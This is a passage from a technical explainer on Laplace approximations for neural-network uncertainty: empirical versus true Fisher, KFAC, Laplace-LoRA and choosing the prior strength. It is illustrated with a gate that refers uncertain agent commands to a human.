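| GGN | First derivatives of the network, second derivatives of the loss at its output | No | Equals the Hessian if all residuals are zero or the network is linear in its weights |
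| Fisher | Gradients for labels drawn from the model | No | Equals the GGN for squared error and cross-entropy |
| Empirical Fisher | Gradients for the training labels | No | Approaches the Fisher if the model's probabilities are correct and data are plentiful |

Replacing the Fisher with the empirical Fisher can reverse which of two inputs is ranked as more uncertain. Suppose an adapter is trained on 1,000 examples of command A, all labelled safe, and four examples of command B, two labelled safe and two unsafe. It gives A a 0.998 probability of being safe and B a probability of 0.5. The Fisher curvature is 1,000 × 0.998 × 0.002 = 2.0 for A and 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 for B. With λ = 1, the logit variances are 0.33 for A and 0.50 for B, so B is more uncertain.

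The empirical Fisher squares the residuals instead, so an example counts less as evidence the better the model fits it. This gives 1,000 × 0.002² = 0.004 for A and 4 × 0.5² = 1.0 for B, so the variances become 1.00 and 0.50. A gate on logit variance would now stop A, which has 1,000 examples, more readily than B, which has four.

Kunstner and colleagues show that under squared error the empirical Fisher falls to zero as the fit becomes perfect, even though the Hessian does not. In classification, the true Fisher also shrinks as probabilities approach 1, but much more slowly. A good fit doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher is close to correct. In their logistic regression examples, it was badly wrong for models that were at least 85% accurate and nearly right for one that was 73% accurate, because only the 73% model's assumptions matched the data.

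Avoiding the problem takes no extra computation, because drawing one label from the model's prediction for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warned that the empirical Fisher was considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. The confusion persists, for example in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026), which treats the GGN and the "(empirical)" Fisher as equivalent.

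*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines the curvature first as an empirical Fisher averaged over examples, then as a true Fisher summed over them. λ has a different meaning under each definition, so an engineer reusing a published value should check which definition the code uses. Confusingly, statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine-learning researchers call simply the Fisher.

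### Predicting with the linearised network

The GGN is the exact curvature of a network linearised in its weights. Immer and colleagues conclude that predictions should also come from the linearised network, since the Gaussian describes uncertainty about that network. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using the same Gaussian to make predictions with the original network and with the linearised one. They also measured how well the entropy of each prediction separated these photographs from unfamiliar images of house numbers.

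| Prediction method | Accuracy | AUROC for unfamiliar images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 80.92% | 0.792 | 0.066 |
| Sampled weights in the original network | 21.74% | 0.689 | 0.095 |
| Sampled weights in the linearised network | 81.37% | 0.843 | 0.084 |

Using sampled weights in the original network destroyed its accuracy. Linearising the network restored accuracy and improved the detection of unfamiliar images, but calibration on familiar images was still worse than with the trained weights alone.

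Immer and colleagues illustrated the problem with a two-weight model, a smooth step controlled by a slope and a shift, which they fitted to data that rose from 0 to 1. The true posterior contained only positive slopes, but the Gaussian approximation is symmetric and spread into negative ones. In the original model, a negative slope makes the step fall instead of rise. The linearised model only extends the behaviour near the trained weights, so the same samples distort its predictions much less.

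### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation dropped the gradient term by assuming that training had reached a minimum, but in practice training only gets close to one. A leftover gradient g shifts the centre of the Gaussian by −(H + λI)⁻¹g. If the two-weight adapter still had a gradient of 0.5 on each weight, the familiar command's logit would be off by 0.5/41, or 0.01, and the unfamiliar one's by 0.5/1.1, or 0.45. The larger error would move the unfamiliar command's probability from 0.88 to 0.82 or 0.92, depending on the sign. Stopping training early therefore causes the largest errors in the flat directions that unfamiliar inputs depend on.

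The variance formula still works. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the linearised method gives a valid covariance at any weights if the penalty is strictly convex, as it is here. Immer and colleagues also corrected the centre by continuing to optimise the linearised model. This improved results on some small datasets, but it requires storing the Jacobian of every training example, which rules it out for large networks.

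The Gaussian also leaves out the solutions that training from other random seeds would reach. Jain and Bates retrained networks with different seeds and with randomly reweighted training data, and found that the seeds accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty. Their comparison did not include a Laplace approximation, but it suggests that the approximation will tend to be too confident where nearby weights agree but distant ones do not.

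Treating the loss as quadratic can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the loss for one weight is 10w⁴, which is flat at w = 0 and rises steeply further out. Its second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so with λ = 1 the Laplace variance is 1. Integrating the posterior numerically gives a variance of 0.10. The approximation overstates the variance tenfold, and a gate that used it would defer too often.

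### The objection from singular learning theory

Statisticians call a model regular at a given setting of its weights if the Fisher information there is positive in every direction, and singular otherwise. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes networks of virtually any architecture as singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) argues that the Laplace approximation is therefore invalid for such networks.

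Their proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it does not change what the network computes. Every non-trivial ReLU network therefore has at least one direction with no curvature. This makes the determinant of the Hessian zero at a perfect fit, so classical formulas that divide by it are undefined.

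The loss can also be far from quadratic in directions that are not exactly flat. In a regular model with d weights, the classical measure of complexity is d/2. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces it with the learning coefficient, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. For a network with 21 weights, d/2 is 10.5. For one of the functions that Murfet and colleagues tested, the learning coefficient would be 8 if the loss had some exactly flat directions and were quadratic in all the others. They estimated it at 0.56, so the loss near the solution is far from quadratic, much like the 10w⁴ example.

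They also tested the approximation directly on small regression networks. Its error was at least ten times that of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior itself. When they applied it to the last two layers, the calculation became numerically unstable.

However, it also did very badly on the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be sound. Singularity cannot explain this, because with their squared-error loss and Gaussian prior, the posterior over a final linear layer is exactly Gaussian. A mistake in scaling or centring the Gaussian seems more likely, so the experiment is weaker evidence about singularity.

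The prior and the linearisation address part of the objection. When H is a GGN or a Fisher matrix, adding λI raises the curvature in every direction to at least λ, so the inverse always exists. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses a damping term for the same purpose.

Linearisation then removes the effect of weight directions that don't change the output to first order. Take a ReLU unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, both equal to 1 after training, so that a positive input x gives the output abx. Raising a and lowering b by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so J is zero along this direction and it adds nothing to v(x), however wide the Gaussian is there. In the original network, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 makes the output zero. With λ = 1, that step is 1.4 standard deviations long, so random samples will often go about that far.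 This is one way sampling in the original network can ruin predictions that the linearised network preserves.

A gate is meant to detect directions that are flat on the training data but change the output for a new input, so degeneracy is useful for gating. *Dead Directions* (2026) similarly treats degeneracy as information about which directions do not affect the learned function.

The reply leaves two difficulties. The variance is still too large where the loss rises only through higher-order terms, and it depends on how a network divides its scale between layers. For example, before any data arrive, a unit with a = b = 1 has a logit variance of 2 at x = 1 and λ = 1, while a unit with a = 2 and b = ½ computes the same function but has a variance of 4.25. The penalty on large weights favours the balanced version, though training may not reach it. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace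 Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) develops a version of the method for this problem. The objection is stronger against methods that choose λ through the determinant of the curvature, because every flat direction affects that determinant.

Even a mathematically valid covariance may contribute little in practice. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026) used a Fisher-based Laplace approximation to predict the quality of computer-generated molecules. Replacing its covariance with an isotropic one, equally wide in every direction, worked almost as well. The paper concludes that its score is closer to sensitivity to small weight changes than to epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense.

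In the two-command example, the same replacement would give both commands a variance of 1 and erase the difference between 380 training examples and one. An engineer can easily run this comparison on a real gate because the isotropic version needs no curvature. If the two versions rank errors equally well, the curvature isn't worth computing.

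## Approximations that fit a large model

The two-weight adapter needed a curvature matrix with only four entries. An attention layer in LlaMA2-7B can have a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights. Its curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of those weights, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 1.1 petabytes, and inverting the matrix would take roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations. The model has more than a hundred such layers, and its full curvature matrix also has entries for pairs of weights in different layers.

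Practical methods keep a small part of this information. The table shows what each would store for the one layer.

| Method | Numbers stored | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full curvature of the layer | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | Links to other layers |
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | All links between weights |
| KFAC | 33.5 million | Links to other layers, and any relation between the sizes of inputs and gradients |
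| Ten steepest directions | 168 million | Curvature in all other directions |
| 10,000 weights chosen at random | 100 million | Uncertainty about all other weights |
| Rank-8 adapter with compressed KFAC | 82,000 | Uncertainty about the frozen weights, and most of the adapter's own curvature |

### The diagonal

The diagonal method keeps only each weight's own curvature, so inverting the matrix takes one division per weight. It fails when the data constrain a combination of weights but not the individual weights. One example is the earlier model that multiplied two inputs by two weights and added the results. Suppose it has 100 training examples with both inputs equal to 1, a loss of half the squared error, and λ = 1. Then all four entries of H are 100.

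| Input | Variance from the full matrix | Variance from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), familiar | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| (3, 0), unfamiliar | 4.5 | 0.09 |

With the diagonal approximation, both weights appear well measured, although the data fixed only their sum. The unfamiliar input therefore gets a lower uncertainty than the familiar one, and a gate based on these estimates would stop the familiar input instead. Yang and colleagues tested the diagonal approximation on real adapters and found no consistent improvement in calibration or negative log-likelihood.

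Most training runs already produce a rough estimate of the Fisher diagonal. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, but this average needs rescaling because Adam squares the mean gradient of a batch. Near a minimum, the gradients of separate examples largely cancel, so with B examples in a batch the average is about B times too small. With 10,000 training examples and batches of 4, an engineer would multiply it by 4 to undo the batching and by 10,000 to turn the mean over examples into a sum.

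The result is still an empirical Fisher, so it shrinks too fast as the fit improves. It also mixes in gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were different. Like any other diagonal approximation, it ignores correlations between weights.

### From gradients to two small matrices

KFAC keeps the links within a layer by using the structure of the layer's gradient. The layer multiplies its input a by the weight matrix W to produce the output s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of a label's log-probability with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ. For that weight and the one connecting input l to output k, a single example contributes this to the Fisher:

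gᵢaⱼ × gₖaₗ = (aⱼaₗ) × (gᵢgₖ)

So far this is exact. The approximation comes when KFAC averages the two brackets separately over the examples and multiplies the averages:

F ≈ N (G ⊗ C), where C is the average of aaᵀ and G is the average of ggᵀ

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of G by the whole of C. Both factors are 4,096 by 4,096 here, so together they have 33.5 million entries, the figure in the table. The factors are larger relative to the weights when a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs has 45 million weights, but its factors have 138 million entries.

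N is easy to get wrong in a language model because the model applies the same layer at every position in a text. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) sets N to the number of positions that contribute to the factors. Counting texts instead could understate the curvature by a factor of up to 300 if each text has 300 tokens.

Inverting the approximation requires only the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the two factors. An eigenvector of C with eigenvalue c and one of G with eigenvalue γ together define a direction in weight space with posterior variance 1/(Ncγ + λ). C records which activity patterns the training data produced at the layer's input. If a new command produces a pattern that was rare in training, c is small and the variance is close to the prior's 1/λ. In the two-weight example, KFAC reproduces the full matrix exactly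 and gives 0.09 and 4.5.

KFAC is inaccurate when large inputs tend to come with small gradients. For example, a weight in a larger model might have an input of 3 in half of 100 examples and 1 in the other half. In the first half, the model gives its answer about 99% probability, so the squared gradient averages 0.01. In the second, it splits its probability evenly between two answers, so the squared gradient averages 0.25. The true average of a²g² is 0.17, but KFAC multiplies the separate averages of a² and g², which gives 5 × 0.13 = 0.65. With λ = 1, KFAC therefore gives the weight a variance of 0.015 instead of the correct 0.056.

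Eigenvalue-corrected KFAC (EK-FAC) reduces this error. It keeps KFAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each combined direction, which would give the correct 0.17 here. This adds 16.8 million numbers for the attention layer.

### Low-rank and sketched curvature

The Lanczos algorithm can find the directions of highest curvature without building the curvature matrix. It needs only the product of the matrix with chosen vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute each product with about as much computation as a few gradients. The library by Weber and colleagues offers this method. It stores the leading eigenvectors in a matrix U and their eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix S, and uses (USUᵀ + λI)⁻¹ as the covariance.

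Every direction outside U keeps the prior variance. If λ = 1 and the program drops a direction with a curvature of 5, the variance in that direction is 1 instead of 0.17. A low-rank method therefore overstates uncertainty, and a gate that uses it tends to defer too often. Each eigenvector also has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing ten of them for a model with 7 billion weights would take 280 gigabytes.

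Fixing some of the weights has the opposite effect. For a given λ, the output variance from a subset of weights can never exceed the variance from all of them. This follows from another way of writing the variance:

v(x) = the largest value of 2Ju − uᵀ(H + λI)u over all changes u to the weights

Holding some weights fixed leaves fewer possible weight changes, so the maximum over them cannot increase. This is true whether the weights left free are a random subset, the last layer or adapters.

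Sketching replaces a large matrix with a small random sample or projection of it. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use a simple version in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it in many steps to generate data. The method picks m weights at random from all layers, computes the curvature among those weights only, and inverts the resulting m by m matrix. At each step of generation, it adds the variance that the chosen weights cause in the network's output.

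Gupta and colleagues prove that the error of this sketch shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, provided m is at least the number of outputs in the training data. This condition is feasible for a model that makes one yes-or-no judgement on each of 10,000 examples, but impossible for a 7-billion-weight language model that scores 32,000 tokens at each of 3 million positions, because its 96 billion outputs outnumber its weights.

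A more serious limitation for gating is that the guarantee doesn't cover exactly flat directions, which are the ones that make unfamiliar inputs uncertain. To simplify the proof, Gupta and colleagues replace the inverse of H + λI with a pseudoinverse, which assigns these directions zero variance. With the λ = 10⁻⁶ used in their experiments, the real inverse would assign them a variance of one million.

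### Laplace-LoRA step by step

A rank-8 adapter for the attention layer consists of a matrix A of 8 by 4,096 and a matrix B of 4,096 by 8. The model adds the product BA to the frozen weights, so training changes only 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues call their method for such adapters Laplace-LoRA. It has five steps:

1. Train the adapter in the ordinary way. Yang and colleagues kept only the logits of the tokens that stood for the possible answers.
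2. Run the training examples through the finished model and accumulate KFAC factors, treating A and B as two separate linear layers. Each has one factor of 8 by 8 and one of 4,096 by 4,096.
3. Compress the large factor as it accumulates. The program holds a matrix with ten columns, appends each new activation or gradient vector as an eleventh, and uses a singular value decomposition to reduce the result to the ten strongest columns.
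4. Tune λ, either on the training data through the marginal likelihood (the probability of the data averaged over the prior) or on held-out examples.
5. For a new input, compute the gradient of each answer's logit with respect to the adapter, and combine these gradients with the factors to get the covariance of the logits. Then draw logits from that Gaussian, turn each draw into probabilities, and average them.

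The compression in step 3 brings the total down to about 82,000 numbers. Without it, the two large factors would require 33.5 million, as many as KFAC for the frozen layer itself, and the adapter would save no memory.

But the compression also gives the prior a lot of influence. Each of the two adapter matrices has 32,768 weights. With a rank-8 adapter and ten retained columns, the data reduce the variance in at most 80 directions per matrix. In the other 32,688 directions, λ alone determines the variance.

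Step 5 uses sampling because the probit approximation from the two-command example ignores how logits vary together. If the logits of all four answers rise by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, but the probit formula still counts that variation as uncertainty. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, sampling with the full covariance had the highest accuracy throughout and was among the best on negative log-likelihood.

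The 2023 results strongly supported the method. On the smallest of the six tasks, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, LlaMA2-7B's calibration error fell from 31.2% to 2.1%, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. Computing the factors once would add about 1% to the training time. The method was less reliable on Mistral-7B. There it had the best negative log-likelihood on all six tasks, but it raised the calibration error from 8.5% to 21.6% on a set of easy science questions.

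*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Kronecker factors take so much memory that the procedure needs the extra approximation in step 3, and that step 5 needs backpropagation for every new input. A multiple-choice question with four answers requires the gradients of four logits, but a 50-token shell command would require 1.6 million if the program considered every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 at each position. An agent could therefore use the method only on a short list of candidates, or on a separate judgement such as whether the command is safe.

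Jiang and Park avoid the backward passes by drawing several sets of adapter weights, running one forward pass with each, and averaging the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens. Their method predicts with the original network instead of the linearised one. Predicting this way ruined accuracy in the image experiments by Immer and colleagues, but Jiang and Park report that accuracy held up or improved. They also report that choosing λ and the number of layers to include involves a tradeoff between calibration on one side and accuracy and speed on the other.

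They also skip the training in step 1. A new adapter starts with B at zero, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as released. The Gaussian around that starting point describes uncertainty about the released model, within the limited set of changes the adapter can make. With B at zero, changing A has no effect on the output, so A has no curvature and its variance comes from the prior alone, while B's variance also depends on the data.

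An even smaller version puts a square matrix R between A and B and trains only R. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) fix A and B in advance, by default from the strongest directions of the frozen weights. At rank 8, R has 64 entries, so its full curvature matrix has only 4,096 entries and needs no Kronecker factors. They report that a covariance of rank 2 is often enough. The method can capture uncertainty only about changes of the form ARB, so the score omits uncertainty about any other directions a task depends on.

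### Whether the last layer is enough

Last-layer Laplace treats everything before the final layer as fixed. For a model that judges commands as safe or unsafe from 4,096 features, the final layer has at most 8,192 weights. The full curvature matrix then has 67 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store and invert. A language model's output layer is much larger. In LlaMA2-7B, it has a row for each of 32,000 tokens, or 131 million weights, about eight times as many as the attention layer. Yang and colleagues included only the adapter on the output layer in their last-layer version.

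Researchers disagree about how much this shortcut loses. In *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025) used the form that needs the least compute, a diagonal approximation on the last layer, with models that turn text into vectors for search. Each model specialised in different languages, and they fitted the approximation for each one on 50 labelled examples per language. For every query, their system gave more weight to the models with lower variance. This combination retrieved better results than equal weighting and did about as well as always picking the right specialist, so even this crude score contained useful information about which model to trust.

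Gupta and colleagues argue that the last layer alone is inadequate because it misses uncertainty that arises earlier in the network. They generated synthetic curves with diffusion models and kept the half or quarter with the lowest uncertainty scores. They then used a separate classifier to distinguish the generated curves from real ones. The table shows how far filtering moved the classifier's accuracy towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. A negative number means filtering made the generated curves easier to spot.

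| Type of curve | Last layer only | Random weights from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 47% | 93% |
| Waves with changing frequency | 59% | 74% |
| Waves that die away | −19% | 85% |

The last layer did worse on all three problems, though it still helped on two. The problems are small and synthetic. For the third, the paper reports 85% for the random weights in its table and 76% in its text, but the gap is large with either figure.

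A network with three weights shows how both results could be right. It computes h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and then the logit bh, with all three weights equal to 1. As before, x₁ marks a command to a familiar service and x₂ marks one to an unfamiliar service. The fine-tuning data contain only commands to the familiar service and contribute a total curvature of 40 at the output. We set λ = 1.

Both commands give the last layer the same input, h = 1, so a last-layer approximation must assign them the same variance, 1/41 or 0.024. An approximation over all three weights gives 0.025 for the familiar command and 1.5 for the unfamiliar one. If the first layer instead passed x₁ and x₂ on as separate features, each with its own weight in the last layer, the last-layer approximation would give variances of 0.024 and 1 and rank the commands correctly.

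The last layer is thus enough when the earlier layers keep unfamiliar inputs separate from familiar ones. Developers train embedding models to place texts with different meanings apart, which would help Lim and colleagues' method. A diffusion model isn't trained to do this. It also reruns its whole network at every step, so mistakes from the early layers can build up. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

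The choice of prior accounts for some of the disagreement as well. Yang and colleagues compared the last layer with all adapter layers under two ways of setting λ. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives these negative log-likelihoods:

| How they set λ | Trained weights only | Last layer | All adapter layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood on the training data | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
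| Held-out examples | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The last layer looks clearly inadequate when the marginal likelihood sets λ, but it nearly catches up with all layers when held-out examples set λ. The two rows also differ in how much data the models trained on and when training stopped, so λ may not explain the whole change. On legal questions, which were unlike the fine-tuning data, the order reversed. The calibration error was 34% for the last layer and 25% for all layers with the marginal likelihood, and 16% and 24% with held-out examples.

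Weber and colleagues' small regression test was just as sensitive to tuning. They fitted a three-layer network to noisy points on a sine wave. When they chose λ by a grid search on the marginal likelihood, the diagonal approximation had the best (lowest) negative log-likelihood, 0.77, and the last-layer approximation had the worst, 1.53. When they tuned λ and the assumed noise together to minimise the negative log-likelihood, the last-layer approximation was best at 0.45 and the diagonal was worst at 2.58.

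This pattern fits the earlier result about fixed weights. At the same λ, the last layer's variance is at most that of the full network. Lowering λ raises the last layer's variance, and calibration depends heavily on its overall size. But no value of λ can give different variances to two commands with the same last-layer features. A company should therefore compare the two versions by how well they rank its own agent's errors, since good calibration after tuning λ could hide this failure.

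### How large a model

Before Laplace-LoRA, Yang and colleagues knew of only one application of the Laplace approximation to a language model, in which Daxberger and colleagues used a last-layer approximation on a model with 66 million weights. Laplace-LoRA used a model about a hundred times larger, but its posterior covered only the adapter. Jiang and Park also work with models of about 7 billion weights. Samplawski and colleagues put a posterior on the adapter of a model with 32 billion weights, but they used variational inference, which learns the width of the Gaussian during training and doesn't compute curvature. Their posterior covers only as many dimensions per layer as the adapter's rank, so the size of the base model is a poor guide to how much uncertainty the posterior can represent.

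The largest curvature calculations come from separate research on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example counted more in training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion weights. They included the weights of the feed-forward layers but not those of the attention layers.

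Influence functions and Laplace variances need the same inverse:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Influence of a training example on an output, up to sign | J(x) (H + λI)⁻¹ g |
| Variance of the output | J(x) (H + λI)⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ |

Here g is the training example's gradient. A developer that had already computed the EK-FAC factors could therefore get the variance of a logit from one backward pass and some matrix multiplications. A large developer would have enough storage and computing power to run a curvature gate on a model of that size.

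Grosse and colleagues checked their influence estimates against other ways of calculating influence, but did not test whether the variances predicted the models' mistakes, so their checks don't show whether the gate would catch errors. An approximation can be good enough to find influential training examples and still give poor variances. Influence depends on how the inverse curvature acts on training gradients, which lie mostly in directions that the data constrain, while the variance for an unfamiliar input depends on the flat directions, where the prior matters more than the curvature.

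## Setting the prior, and working without the training data

The two-command example used λ = 1 without giving a reason. The choice hardly matters for the familiar service, because about 380 training examples contribute a curvature of 40. The unfamiliar service's single example contributes only 0.1, so most of the constraint on its weight comes from λ.

| λ | Logit variance, familiar | Logit variance, unfamiliar | Probability of being safe, familiar | Probability of being safe, unfamiliar |
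|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 5.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the agent runs the command to the unfamiliar service at λ = 1 but refers it to the engineer at λ = 0.1. The decision changes at about λ = 0.26, even though the network and its training data stay the same.

λ can also change which of two commands looks more uncertain. Take a third command, to the familiar service, with input (3, 0). Its logit variance is 9/(40 + λ), which is 0.22 at λ = 1, well below the unfamiliar command's 0.91. At λ = 10 the order reverses, with 0.18 against 0.10. A bad choice of λ can therefore lower a gate's AUROC as well as distort its probabilities.

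### Two ways to choose λ

One option is to pick the λ with the highest marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Under the Laplace approximation, its logarithm is

log p(data | θ*) − ½ log det(H + λI) + (d/2) log λ − (λ/2)‖θ*‖²

where d is the number of weights and ‖θ*‖² is the sum of their squares. The first term measures the fit and doesn't depend on λ. The last term falls as λ rises, and falls faster if the trained weights are large, because a tight prior makes large weights improbable. The two middle terms together rise with λ, because a wide prior wastes probability on weights that fit the data badly. The two effects balance when

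λ = [sum of h/(h + λ) over all directions] / ‖θ*‖²

Here h is the curvature in one direction. The fraction is close to 1 where the data determine the weights and close to 0 where the loss is flat, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine.

In the two-command example, training with λ = 1 on a single example leaves the unfamiliar weight at about 0.12. Suppose training moved the familiar weight to 1 and the frozen model supplies the rest of the 2.0 logit. The balance then gives λ = 1.05, the unfamiliar command has a probability of 0.85, and the agent runs it. If training had moved the familiar weight to 3 instead, λ would be 0.15, the probability would be 0.78, and the agent would refer the command to a human. The uncertainty about one service thus depends on how far training moved the weight for the other. This is reasonable if the two weights are alike, since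 one large weight makes others more plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

The other option is to try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out examples. This measures predictions directly, but the result depends on which examples the developer holds out. The familiar command's probability changes by only about 0.00002 between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1, so even hundreds of held-out examples of that service would barely help the developer choose between them. One held-out example of the unfamiliar service would be enough. If its label is "safe", the loss is 0.17 at λ = 1 and 0.27 at λ = 0.1, so the developer picks 1. If its label is "unsafe", the losses are 1.88 and 1.43, so the developer picks 0.1. A validation set for a gate should therefore contain many of the unfamiliar cases that the gate is meant to catch.

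The two criteria can favour different values of λ. On images of digits and clothes, Bergna and colleagues found that the λ with the highest marginal likelihood differed noticeably from the λ with the lowest test loss, and they used validation loss as their main criterion there. The marginal likelihood is still a good option when there are too few labelled examples to hold any out.

Both methods require a trained model. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate λ before fine-tuning starts. They run the pretrained model on the fine-tuning examples and record each residual δ, the label minus the predicted probability, and each gradient g of that probability with respect to the weights that the adapter will change. If a single shift in the weights could explain the residuals, then examples with similar gradients should have similar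 residuals. The size of the shift, as a variance per weight, is

θ̂ = Σ δₙδₘ(gₙ·gₘ) / Σ (gₙ·gₘ)²

with both sums over pairs of different examples. If the residuals are unrelated noise, their products cancel and the estimate is near zero, which calls for a very tight prior. If they line up with the gradients, the estimate is large and the prior should be loose.

An adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, so the variance it gives each weight depends on the rank as well as on λ. The conversion is λ = α/√(θ̂ × rank), where α is LoRA's fixed scaling factor. If the rank rises from 8 to 32 and α stays the same, λ should be halved. An engineer who changes the rank but keeps the old λ changes the prior by accident. On RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, the estimate gave better negative log-likelihood and calibration than the marginal likelihood did.

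The scale of the loss matters too. The Laplace derivation sums the loss over the training examples, so the variance in steep directions shrinks as the dataset grows. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) deliberately average the loss instead. They let the weights vary only in the steepest directions, and add directions until the 90% intervals cover 90% of held-out points. On a noisy wave with 50 training points, this took 2 directions with the averaged loss and 31 with the summed loss. On concrete-strength data, it took 3 with the averaged loss, while the summed loss still covered only about 60% of the points with 50 directions.

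These results don't apply to a gate. Edeling and Coveney's method leaves out the flat directions, which account for most of the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, so little uncertainty remained with the summed loss. In the two-command example, averaging would also shrink the curvatures from 40 and 0.1 to 0.105 and 0.0003. At λ = 1 the logit variances would be 0.90 and 1.00, and a gate could barely distinguish the two services.

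### The same network with a different prior

The marginal likelihood contains the sum of the squared weights, so it also depends on how a ReLU network divides its scale between layers. The earlier unit computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 2 and b = ½, but the sum is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. With ten training examples that all have an input of 1, and a noise variance of 1, the marginal likelihood is highest at λ = 0.49 in the first case and λ = 0.23 in the second.

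*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* measured this on a small network that classifies pictures of clothes. The researchers made 20 copies of the trained network and randomly rescaled each hidden unit, typically multiplying or dividing by up to about 2.7, without changing the network's outputs. They then chose λ separately for each copy and for each of 20 networks trained from scratch.

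| Standard deviation across 20 networks | Rescaled copies | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithm of λ | 0.356 | 0.016 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.0045 | 0.0088 |
| Calibration error | 0.0059 | 0.0046 |
| Accuracy | 0.0008 | 0.0040 |

Rescaling changed the selected λ about 22 times as much as retraining did. The largest λ was 4.14 times the smallest, and for some images, the probabilities that two copies assigned to the same class differed by as much as 0.26. A gate with a fixed threshold could therefore pass a case with one copy and stop it with another.

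However, the random factors were artificial, and ordinary training with a penalty on large weights kept the retrained networks' scales so similar that λ hardly changed among them. Three image networks that the researchers trained normally and didn't rescale gave a more worrying result. After a KFAC Laplace approximation, their average confidence was 53%, although they were right 77% of the time. Balancing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights before choosing λ cut the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.13 and barely changed accuracy.

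The balancing method doesn't work on networks with normalisation layers, which include nearly all language models. But a LoRA adapter can be rescaled in a similar way, whatever the rest of the network contains, because doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product BA unchanged. The unit with weights a and b behaves just like a rank-1 adapter on positive inputs. The paper doesn't test adapters, but an engineer could check one in a few minutes by rescaling its matrices this way, choosing λ again, and seeing whether any decisions change.

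### Reusing λ on a larger model

Tuning λ on a large model takes a lot of computing, so it would help to choose λ on a small model and reuse it. This doesn't work with an ordinary prior, because a wider network has more weights, and each adds to the output's variance. Under the prior alone, a last-layer Laplace approximation gives the output a variance equal to the sum of the squared features divided by λ. If each feature has a size of about 1, the variance is 128/λ at width 128 and 2,048/λ at width 2,048, so the wider network would need a λ 16 times as large to keep the variance the same.

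σTransfer, the method of Bergna and colleagues, divides the prior variance of the output weights by the width. The output variance is then the average squared feature divided by λ, which is about 1/λ at either width. Other layers get their own factors, which depend on how many inputs and outputs they have. The researchers prove that once this prior variance settles down as the width grows, the posterior variance and the best λ settle down too, under certain conditions.

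The features also have to behave alike at different widths, so the method relies on the maximal update parametrization (μP), which scales the initial weights and learning rates so that narrow and wide networks train in the same way. μP isn't enough on its own, because with an ordinary prior, the best λ drifted even faster in μP networks than in conventionally trained ones.

The researchers trained language models of widths 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 on a billion tokens of web text, then fitted classifiers for ten tasks on top of each. With conventional training and an ordinary prior, the λ selected by the marginal likelihood rose by about 0.65 bits each time the width doubled, with no sign of levelling off. One bit is a factor of two. They also tested public models with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The table compares the λ chosen on each and shows how much reusing the smaller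 model's λ raised the larger model's negative log-likelihood.

| Models | Method | Average gap in λ | Average increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128 to 2,048 | Conventional | 2.65 bits | 0.013 |
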